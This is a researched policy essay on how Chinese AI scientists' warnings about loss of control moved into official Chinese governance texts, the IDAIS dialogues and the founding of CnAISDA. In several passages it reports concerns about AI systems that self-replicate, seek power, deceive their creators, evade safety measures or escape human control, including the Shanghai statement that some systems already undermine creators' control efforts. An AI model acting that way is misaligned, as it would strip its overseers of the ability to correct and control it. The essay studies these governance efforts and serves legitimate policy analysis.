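### Lectures and internal reports

A Politburo lecture gives a scientist about an hour with the most powerful audience in China. Gao Wen gave one in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning gave one in April 2025. Both times, the public learned the lecturer's name and could read a summary of Xi's remarks but did not see the lecture, so it is very hard to tell whether Xi took anything from it.

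In 2018 Xi said that China must ensure AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". Gao may or may not have suggested the phrase. In June 2019 the scholars on MOST's expert committee repeated Xi's phrase in the Governance Principles.

Written reports are a slower route. An agency or academy funds a study, scholars write it up for officials, and sometimes they also publish a public version. The 2021 paper on AGI risk by Liu and colleagues came out of an advisory project, so it is probably one of these public versions. It is unclear whether any official read the passage about an intelligence explosion.

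Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance also gathers expert views for policy. Xue directs it, Yao chairs its academic committee and Zhang Ya-Qin sits on that committee, according to Tsinghua's introduction to its Chinese translation of Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In a draft report on global AI governance, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, the institute compiled key questions for the next three to five years of AI from experts' remarks at public and closed-door meetings. In the entry on safety, it predicted that people would struggle to agree on a definition soon. It also gave several ways to classify risks, one of which separated threats to human survival from ordinary risks. Extinction therefore came up, but the draft doesn't show who raised it or how seriously the others took it.

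Legal scholars have worked more openly, by drafting entire laws. In August 2023 a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law, which appeared in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhou Hui, who led the work, went further in an essay in late 2025. He cited leading AI scientists' warnings about superintelligence and argued that the State Council should have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The scientists' argument had reached a senior lawyer, but China still has no comprehensive AI law that could include it.

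### State laboratories and standards drafting

State-backed laboratories can give officials test results as well as opinions. Shanghai AI Laboratory has begun to publish policy papers alongside its technical work. In July 2024, it released "AI Safety as Global Public Goods" with a group of influential policy advisers. The report urged governments to fund tools that assess AI risk and to share them through international networks of safety institutions, as Sheehan recounts. The advisers also give the laboratory a way into government, because they can raise the report's proposals in their other meetings, which outsiders can't observe.

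In a November 2025 report, researchers at CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. They gave loss of control over AGI a "medium-low" priority because they considered it extremely serious but unlikely in the near term. They still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

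The same CAICT report had much firmer evidence about cyberattacks. The institute tested 15 open-source coding models from three Chinese developers and found that non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. An official who relied on CAICT would therefore have had test results to justify worrying about misuse, but only theoretical grounds for worrying about loss of control.

Standards committees turn scientists' concerns into technical requirements. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) followed the usual steps in its work on recommendation algorithms. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance, effectively run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), to form a technical committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They held workshops with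 academics, think tanks and platform companies, and drafted technical requirements for news recommendations. By 2020 the alliance was offering companies a certificate based on those requirements, and binding rules followed at the end of 2021.

Sheehan pieced this together largely from a slide deck on the alliance's website. He regarded the committee's work as a preview of the regulation and did not claim that its members wrote the final text. In September 2023 the alliance created a similar committee for AI safety and security, under the same CAICT director, Shi Lin. TC260 has since set up its own working group on the subject. Its Frameworks list some of the contributing organisations, but not what each of them proposed.

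### The 2025 World Internet Conference report

Scientists can also reach the CAC through the World Internet Conference, which it organises. In November 2025 the conference's expert committee on AI released a report on a global framework for AI safety. Zeng led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed.

They wrote that fast-advancing AI endangered strategic stability, international security "and even human survival". They discussed cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and missiles, and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. They proposed a wider system centred on the UN because only a small group of countries took part in cross-border testing of frontier models. The system would include shared testing tools and early warnings, joint limits on the use of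 AI in weapons-related fields, and emergency procedures for a catastrophic risk. Those procedures could involve suspending dangerous experiments and halting the deployment of a model.

AI Safety in China found much more about frontier risk in this report than in the conference's earlier publications, and thought the report could influence the CAC. It also found that the official readouts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Zeng had got his concerns into a document with the conference's name on it, but senior officials did not take them up publicly at the event.

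Eight months later Xi called for early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The overlap with Zeng's report is weak evidence of influence, because both phrases are common in Chinese policy. MOST's committee had already asked for a risk-warning mechanism and emergency arrangements in the 2021 Ethical Norms. A proposal to halt the deployment of a dangerous model is far more specific, so it would be easier to trace if it appeared in a later official text.

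### Commentary after publication

After an official text is published, scholars also explain it in state media. This route is the easiest to see because the articles carry the experts' names, but it provides the least evidence of who influenced whom. Sheehan distinguishes articles that prepare the ground for a policy from those that justify it afterwards. An expert who praises a new rule may have helped write it, or may have first seen it when it was published.

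In November 2022, a week after the Foreign Ministry released a position paper on AI ethics, Zeng published an article praising it in China Daily's global edition (Zeng (2022), in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*). In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, Yao (2026) quoted an expert, Wei Yiming, who called the ten departments' 2026 ethics-review guideline an important extension and improvement of the existing system. World Internet Conference (2026) published similar remarks in May about its own AI guideline. Zhang Linghan stressed the guideline's point that human leadership must not be weakened, and a senior Alibaba executive described his company's ethics committee.

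Such articles can still affect policy. Prominent state outlets show lower-level regulators what the party cares about, so an expert's published interpretation of a vague clause may influence how officials apply it.

### A worked example: "always under human control"

On 18 October 2023, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, as recorded in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). One clause in it matches the norms that MOST's committee, under Xue, had issued two years earlier, character for character. The Chinese text of the Initiative has other close matches with the committee's work:

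| Subject | The MOST committee | The 2023 Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring that AI always remains under human control | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 (2021) | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 |
| Qualities that AI should have | 可验证、可审核、可监督、可追溯、可预测、可信赖: verifiable, auditable, supervisable, traceable, predictable, trustworthy (2021) | 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖: the same list without "verifiable" and "predictable" |
| Governance frameworks and standards based on broad consensus | 形成具有广泛共识的人工智能治理框架和标准规范 (2021) | 形成具有广泛共识的人工智能治理框架和标准规范 |
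| Human well-being as the goal, with the safety of society and respect for people's rights and interests as preconditions | 以增进人类共同福祉为目标 … 以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提 (2019) | 以增进人类共同福祉为目标，以保障社会安全、尊重人类权益为前提 |

Any one of these similarities might be a coincidence or a stock phrase, but together they make it almost certain that the Initiative's drafters used the committee's texts, or other documents that had borrowed from them. Sheehan also counts the Initiative among the major documents whose language MOST's expert committees influenced.

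One such intermediate document is the Foreign Ministry paper that Zeng praised, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). In it, the ministry said that governments should require developers to keep AI "always under the control of humans". The committee had put the clause among general principles for everyone who works with AI, but the 2022 paper and the Initiative both apply it to developers. The two diplomatic texts also share lines about agile governance and the "power boundaries" of organisations involved in AI. The clause therefore most likely passed from the committee to the Foreign Ministry and then into Xi's Initiative. The Initiative's drafters may also have gone back to the committee's 2019 principles, since the line about the safety of society is missing from the main part of the 2022 paper.

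Diplomats had been arguing about human control of weapons for years before the committee published its norms. Zhu, Qiao and Su (2023), in a Tsinghua CISS report, trace the dispute to UN talks on autonomous weapons that began in 2014. In December 2021, three months after the norms came out, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for weapon systems to be under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time, in its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The ministry then submitted its 2022 ethics paper to a UN meeting on conventional weapons, Wang (2022) reported in *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*. Chinese diplomats therefore had their own reasons to like the committee's sentence, and might have written something similar without it.

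The match also does not show who wrote the clause. Xue chaired the committee, but another member or a ministry official may have written it. The match does not show whether Xi had come to share the scientists' fears either, because leaders announce many texts that their officials have drafted.

The sentence also lost some of its meaning as it passed from the committee to the ministry to Xi. In 2021 it came at the end of a list of people's rights to decide whether to accept an AI service, to stop interacting with it at any time and to halt an AI system at any time. In the 2022 paper, the ministry dropped those rights and placed the clause beside a warning against the premature use of technologies with serious consequences. The Initiative omits that warning, and under it developers are to keep AI under human control while they improve its explainability and the quality of its data (China's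 Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023)). Xi's text also omits the committee's right to halt a system, the part closest to what researchers now mean by loss of control.

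## What did dialogues with foreign scientists add?

In October 2023, four senior Chinese scientists met foreign colleagues at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and signed a joint statement with them. They agreed that an AI system and all its copies should be shut down immediately if certain "red lines" were crossed. This was much stronger than a right to halt an AI system, which the initiative Xi announced that month did not include.

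Dialogues with foreign scientists gave Chinese experts more concrete proposals than most of them had made at home. They also produced a practical argument for officials, which was that China might lose its place in international talks without its own AI safety institute.

### From one sentence to a spending target

In May 2023 Zeng and other Chinese academics and business leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, cause or policy, so signing it committed them to little. Singer and colleagues nevertheless think such signatures helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, which is plausible but hard to test.

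"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which circulated in late 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024, went into far more detail. Yao and Xue wrote it with foreign scientists including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The Oxford group made the same demand of leading developers, and wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. The full text of the group's statement is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from a research centre at Berkeley.

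Later proposals weakened and then dropped the Oxford statement's figure for safety spending. Zhang Ya-Qin, who signed the statement, had lowered his figure to 10% by the following July. By September 2024, the scientists in the same series of meetings wanted safety funds to reach "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. When some of them helped to launch CnAISDA in February 2025, its founding text encouraged countries to invest more but gave no figure.

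### The five dialogues

The Oxford meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao and Zhang convened it with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series. Yao has signed all five statements.

| Meeting | Some of the Chinese signatories | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
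| Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown at red lines, a third of research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zeng, Huang Tiejun, Fu Ying, the heads of Zhipu AI and RealAI | A specific list of red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Fu Ying, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
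| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu Ying, Wei Kai of CAICT | Safety checks before and after release, verifiable red lines, AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The scientists specified the red lines in Beijing. They wanted to prohibit AI that could replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that would help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

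Such a ban is hard to apply, because developers often don't know what a model can do until they have trained it. The Venice group tried to solve this in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) by proposing that experts set an early-warning threshold some way below each red line. For self-replication, a model might cross the threshold by completing a few of the steps needed to copy itself to another computer, and cross the red line by completing all of them unaided. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that could convince other scientists the design was safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release.

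The safety case is the weak point, because the signatories conceded that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control such advanced systems. A developer might therefore be unable to write one honestly, and a regulator would then have to either stop the project or accept a poor argument.

The Shanghai group was more worried about the present, writing that some AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a copy of the dialogues' website, lists Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT among the signatories. CAICT tests models and helps write standards, but Wei and Hu did not speak for the institute, whose researchers still gave loss of control only a "medium-low" priority four months later.

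In London the group put misuse first and mentioned loss of control as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". It wanted governments and developers to agree which cyberattack capabilities should trigger testing and a delayed release, and to do so in law, not only through voluntary promises. According to the full text published by Tsinghua AIR, the scientists thought delay particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. This was awkward for Yao and Zhang to sign, since many of China's best models are open-weight. Three months later Xi was promoting open-source AI in Shanghai. The statement is therefore fairly good evidence that the two scientists do more abroad than repeat the official line.

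### What reached officials

The scientists twice took their proposals directly to the Chinese government. In March 2024 they presented the Beijing red lines to senior officials and company heads. According to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers did not name the officials or report any promise from them. The Shanghai group held similar meetings in July 2025.

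Hinton had even better access that month, when he and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton also told officials at MOST that AI must remain under human control. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), he probably raised loss of control in these meetings, as he had in his public speeches, but the official readouts do not specify which risks came up.

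The dialogues left clearer traces in lower-level documents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that after TC260 published Framework 1.0, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, quoted Hinton and the Venice meeting in a commentary on it. The commentary shows that people in a state laboratory were reading the statements, but it can't show that the Venice statement influenced the Framework, which TC260 released on 9 September 2024, the day after the meeting ended.

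Shanghai AI Laboratory went further and built a testing programme around similar ideas. In July 2025 it published a risk-management framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and then tested 18 large models against them. Two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory did not simply copy the dialogues, because its director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed "yellow lines" for warning and red lines for danger in July 2024, two months before Venice. The laboratory also used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

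### Bletchley and the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Chinese government joined the United States, the European Union and other governments in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Britain had invited China despite fierce opposition, and Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders believed the invitation had come at the last minute. They sent a delegation of academics led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI scientist.

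China signed the Bletchley Declaration eight months before the Third Plenum. This is stronger evidence than anything the scientists signed, because the state itself made the commitment. But governments often accept wording in a joint declaration that they would not choose for a domestic document. The declaration also can't explain the line about human control in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he had announced about two weeks earlier.

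The summit had two longer-lasting results. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models. The governments at the summit also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by Bengio.

Zeng sat on the advisory panel for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in 2025, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped to write it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as senior advisers, lists Zeng as an author, and includes China among the countries that nominated panel members. The report makes no policy recommendations. Advisers commented on drafts, but the writing team had the final say, so the advisers' names do not show that they, let alone the Chinese government, agree with all of it.

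The work may still have helped to spread a common vocabulary. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks. Xue used similar groups in the *People's Daily* five months later, but may not have taken them from this edition, since Zhou had given a similar list in 2024.

By 2026, Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou were helping to plan international research as well as reviewing it. All four sat on the 14-member steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

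### Did "global public good" pass from the scientists to Xi?

Judging only by the dates, the term "public good" could have reached official language through these dialogues. The Oxford group called AI safety a "global public good" in October 2023. Xue was the lead drafter of a July 2024 report called "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", and two months later the scientists in Venice put the phrase in the title of their statement. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an "international public good" that benefits humanity. Xue advises the State Council, so he would be an obvious link.

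However, Xi and the scientists were describing different things. Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and without leaving less for others. Countries tend to spend too little on such goods because each hopes another will pay. AI safety research fits this description well, since a published method for keeping models under control would protect everyone. The scientists used the phrase to argue that governments should fund safety together.

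Xi applied the idea of a public good to AI itself, as a useful technology that rich countries should share. Premier Li Qiang did the same in a July 2025 speech, in which he also promised to help developing countries build up their own AI. In July 2026 Xi again presented AI as a public good and stressed open source (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). A government can see AI as a public good without thinking that it is dangerous.

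Chinese officials were also describing things as public goods before the dialogues began. In the 2010s they called the Belt and Road Initiative an international public good, and in May 2020 Xi promised the World Health Assembly that a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine would become a "global public good". His speechwriters could have applied the same words to AI without a scientist suggesting them.

The Chinese versions of the statements weaken the claim further. The Oxford statement's "global public good" became 全球的共同利益, "the common interest of the world", in Chinese, so Chinese readers did not see the phrase. Only the Venice statement used 全球公共产品, the term Xi had used for vaccines. Xue and his colleagues may even have borrowed the phrase from officials, who already liked it, to win support for safety. This is speculation, but it fits the dates at least as well as the original claim does.

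The phrase was also common outside these meetings. The Manhattan Declaration, from another group of researchers that included Bengio, called for AI itself to be a global public good, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*. Xi's use of the phrase is closer to the declaration's than to the Venice group's.

### How China got a safety institute

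CnAISDA is a much better example of foreign contacts leading to change in China. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. China attended the summit but did not join the agreement, and it had no such institute at the time.

The following month, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a panel on AI safety at its annual conference. When the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about creating a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues found no earlier sign that China might create one.

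Several groups then tried to claim the role. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. A Shanghai group launched in July, and Zeng's own Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance launched in September. That month he also showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Websites appeared claiming to represent such an institute. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy were competing to control the new body.

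They had not settled the matter when the international network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among the ten members that took part, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists three explanations for China's absence that were circulating at the time: bureaucratic delay, the organisers wanting only "like-minded" partners, and Chinese officials fearing the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

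CnAISDA finally appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue introduced it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and Yao gave the keynote. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, promoted it at another event and in the *South China Morning Post*. It has eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
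- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry

CnAISDA's members do not include the rival institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, though Zeng is one of its experts and his academy's institute is a member. Because CnAISDA is a coalition, the government did not have to choose one institute over the others. The most surprising member is the industry development centre, which has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development.

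The body's name is also a compromise. The English name puts "Safety" before "Development", but the Chinese name reverses the order and calls the body a "network" (网络) rather than an association.

### The founding text

At the launch CnAISDA circulated a six-point proposal for international cooperation, part of which Singer and colleagues reprint. They compare it with the stated functions of Britain's institute. It is even closer to the Venice statement from five months earlier:

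| Venice statement, September 2024 | CnAISDA's founding text, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cooperation is "achievable despite geopolitical tensions" | Countries show "strong willingness toward cooperation on AI safety and governance despite geopolitical tensions" |
| States set up safety institutes "to advance testing, research and standards-setting" | Countries set up such bodies "to accelerate evaluation, research, and standard setting" |
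| "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" | "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" |
| "set early-warning thresholds" for models that may be approaching a red line | "set early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |

Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu all signed the Venice statement, so the drafters very probably worked from it. This is the clearest case of wording from the dialogues reaching a body with Chinese government support. But the scientists were reusing their own wording, so it does not show that any official had come to agree with them.

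The drafters adapted the text to suit Beijing. They made the United Nations the main forum for consultation and added help for developing countries, both standard themes of Chinese diplomacy. The reprinted part does not call for safety cases, independent audits or expert approval before release. It keeps one demanding idea, which is that the international community should be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.

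The Chinese version is slightly weaker than the English. In English, CnAISDA wants to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that could be catastrophic. In Chinese, it wants only to give early warning (进行预警) of such systems. A warning can be much vaguer than a threshold, which requires someone to measure a model and act on the result.

### What CnAISDA has done since

As of late 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It had not announced a director, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and grew to more than 100 staff.

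In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who runs a research centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, became the first official to confirm publicly that CnAISDA has some government backing. He said its members had founded it "with the support of the government". This is consistent with Sheehan's report that CnAISDA comes under the commission, though the commission has not announced such an arrangement.

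Huo was speaking at CnAISDA's first major event after Paris, a three-hour plenary at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. No flagship session at the conference had focused on safety before. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in fields such as CBRN weapons. CnAISDA also released an updated set of voluntary commitments by Chinese companies at the session.

CnAISDA's most recent known event, on 18 July 2026, was smaller and more technical. More than 70 people attended the closed-door meeting in Shanghai, including visitors from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how to test frontier models and whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards. Yao named three main risks: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier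 AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Tsinghua University, 2026) still describes CnAISDA as a platform for dialogue and cooperation, and mentions no power to test Chinese companies' models.

The IDAIS organisers have kept up their own ties with Yao. The head of the Safe AI Forum led a delegation to his college in March 2026, a month before the London meeting, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

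### Concern about risk, or fear of being left out?

The government probably acted mainly out of fear of being excluded from the network. By Sheehan's account, China needed an institute to be considered for membership, and the sequence of events is consistent with this. CnAISDA's design also suggests this motive. It can represent China abroad, and its website is only in English, but it was not given the staff or model access it would need to find dangerous models in China.

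Fear of exclusion explains the founding text much less well. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have done the same and still had something to present in Paris. The text's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks" probably reflects the concerns of the scientists behind it, who had been signing similar statements since 2023.

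Most likely, the scientists wanted an institute because they were worried about AI, and they got one when officials had their own reason to want it. Singer and colleagues similarly attribute the government's support mainly to its wish to take part in global discussions.

Officials may have become more concerned since then, but visitors to Shanghai in July 2026 came away with different impressions. People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" still mainly meant security and control of information, and he found loss of control largely absent from companies' priorities. Paul Triolo saw a fast-growing network of safety institutions that included CnAISDA, and thought foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. But he found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most technically capable of them, could legally demand access to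 a company's model before release.

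## What did the 2024 Third Plenum ask for, and why?

Seven months before CnAISDA appeared, the Communist Party promised a system for supervising the safety of AI, which sounded more demanding than what CnAISDA became. The promise takes up twelve Chinese characters in a 60-article decision that the Central Committee adopted at its meeting of 15–18 July 2024. The committee did not specify which dangers it meant or who would do the supervising.

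### How the party wrote the decision

A party congress elects the Central Committee every five years, and the committee holds several full sessions, or plenums, before the next congress. The third usually sets out economic and social reforms. According to the official communiqué, 199 full members and 165 alternates attended the 2024 session. Some experts and scholars who had been delegates to the last party congress also sat in, but the communiqué does not name them.

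*Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, Xi's speech to the plenum, gives the best account of the drafting. The party published it on 21 July, three days after the meeting closed (China Daily, 2024). In November 2023 the Politburo decided to set up a drafting group, which Xi led with Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang as his deputies. On 27 November the Central Committee asked regions, departments and some individuals what the plenum should discuss. The drafting group first met on 8 December and then started writing.

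On 7 May 2024 the party sent a draft to selected members, including retired senior officials. It also sought comments from China's minor political parties, companies, scholars and experts. The group received 1,911 opinions and suggestions and made 221 revisions. These numbers don't give an acceptance rate, because one revision can address many suggestions. The Politburo reviewed drafts twice and its Standing Committee three times. At the plenum, Xi invited members to propose further changes.

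Scholars therefore had a formal chance to comment at least two months before the plenum, but Xi did not name them or describe their suggestions. Without the May draft, outsiders can't tell whether the sentence on AI was there from the start or was added in one of the 221 revisions.

### What the wording and position suggest

The clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度 reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the party's official English text. The word for oversight, jianguan (监管), covers both supervision and regulation. Zhidu (制度), translated as "systems", means a set of rules and procedures more than an organisation. Chinese nouns don't show number, so the translators chose the plural. The committee could have meant a single licensing regime or a collection of standards and inspections.

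The clause comes at the end of article 51, on "public security governance", in the decision's section on national security. The article starts with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and early warning of biological dangers, and ends with cybersecurity and AI. Sheehan inferred from this placement that the leadership was thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics.

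Article 40, in the part on culture, promises better mechanisms for "developing and managing generative artificial intelligence", alongside managing online public opinion and protecting minors on the internet. The drafters would hardly have needed a second clause on AI eleven articles later if they had been thinking only about what chatbots write. This layout supports Sheehan, who was confident that the later clause was about more than generated content.

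AI was the only area in article 51 for which the Central Committee promised to "institute" a system. For nearly everything else, it promised to improve, refine or strengthen systems that already existed. China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, so the drafters apparently did not think those rules amounted to a system for AI safety.

Xi's explanation is another small sign that the clause mattered. When he summarised the security measures for the plenum, he mentioned only two items from article 51, emergency response and AI oversight, and left out food, drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. He gave no reason for including AI.

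The position of the clause indicates roughly how large a danger the party had in mind, but not what would cause it, so it doesn't show that the drafters feared loss of control. An AI failure in a power grid or a terrorist who used a chatbot to make a pathogen would also threaten the public on a large scale. The official translators put AI in the same sentence as cybersecurity, so the clause could also be read more narrowly, as being about hackers and vulnerable software.

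### What officials said the clause meant

The fullest official explanation is in a study guide for party members, which Interpret: China translated as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Two party publishing houses compiled the guide, one under the Propaganda Department and the other under the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Question 97 is about why China must establish the AI oversight system. The translators rendered the same Chinese word as "safety" in the question and "security" in the answer.

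The compilers gave three reasons:

1. **AI is developing quickly.** Large models and generative AI have brought a breakthrough in general-purpose AI. The technology could change employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations.
2. **Growth must not come at the expense of safety.** China should learn from the past mistake of developing first and governing later. Officials should look for loopholes and blind spots in each disruptive innovation and deal with them promptly, because the risks may be hard to foresee.
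3. **China wants to lead global governance.** The United States has safety standards, the European Union has regulations and Britain has held a summit. China should offer its own solutions and oppose attempts to shut countries out of AI technology.

The guide does not mention weapons, machines that deceive people or human extinction. "Controllable" appears only in the old slogan that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan described an "official explainer" that referred to jobs, privacy and international norms but not to frontier risks. His description matches the guide so closely that he was probably describing it, and the two should not count as separate evidence.

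The list of dangers also predates ChatGPT by five years. The compilers took it almost word for word from the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017. That plan had a section headed 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系, "establish an AI anquan supervision and evaluation system", which is very close to the plenum's clause. The plan told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

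The State Council called for an AI oversight system in its 2017 plan for the technology. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) traces the idea only to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In 2024 the Central Committee took the task from the AI plan and put it into the party's main reform programme, among measures against threats to public safety.

Other official commentary was mixed. The strongest support for reading the clause as being about frontier AI risks came from a *People's Daily* article by an official from Jiangsu province. According to Sheehan, the official stressed the potential dangers of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and how to keep general-purpose models safe and controllable. This is much closer to the scientists' language than anything in the study guide. But a provincial official does not speak for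 the Central Committee, even in its own newspaper, and may have been giving a personal interpretation of a vague clause.

Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, was in a better position to know what regulators would do. He gave Xinhua an interview on 12 August about what the plenum meant for governing cyberspace. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, his remarks on AI began with developing China's own large models and computing power, then turned to applications. On safety, he promised standards for testing and emergency response. His examples of misuse were leaks of personal information, false information and violations of intellectual property, which are the CAC's usual concerns. Since his subject was cyberspace, he may also have been thinking mainly of the generative AI clause in article 40, so the interview is weaker evidence about article 51 than his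 rank suggests.

Zhang and Li (2025), economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, saw an economic use for the clause. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* describes oversight as a necessary response to AI's risks and a way to remove institutional obstacles and open up new sources of growth. They wanted the state to lead and to use markets and communities too. Officials who cared mostly about growth could therefore support the clause even if they did not fear advanced AI.

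### Could the experts have prompted it?

The case for expert influence starts with the timing. Less than two weeks before the plenum, Yao and Zhou Bowen argued at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that research should shift towards safety. According to Concordia AI's review of 2024, ministers and other representatives of more than 30 countries also discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety at the conference, and its Shanghai Declaration called for preventing hackers and terrorists from using AI.

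State media were also reporting the scientists' warnings. On 17 July, while the Central Committee was in session, Xinhua published an article about AI agents that might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control. According to Concordia AI, the article cited the *Science* paper that Yao and Xue wrote with Bengio and Hinton.

Xi sent a letter dated 11 June 2024, about a month before the plenum, to Yao, the most prominent Chinese scientist to warn about AI. The full text does not mention AI, safety or risk, so it does not show that Xi was listening to Yao's warnings. Xi thanked Yao for twenty years of teaching and research at Tsinghua. He asked him to keep looking for ways to train innovative people in China, to combine disciplines and to help the country become self-reliant in science and technology. The word "frontier" appears only in the phrase "frontier innovation"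 (前沿创新).

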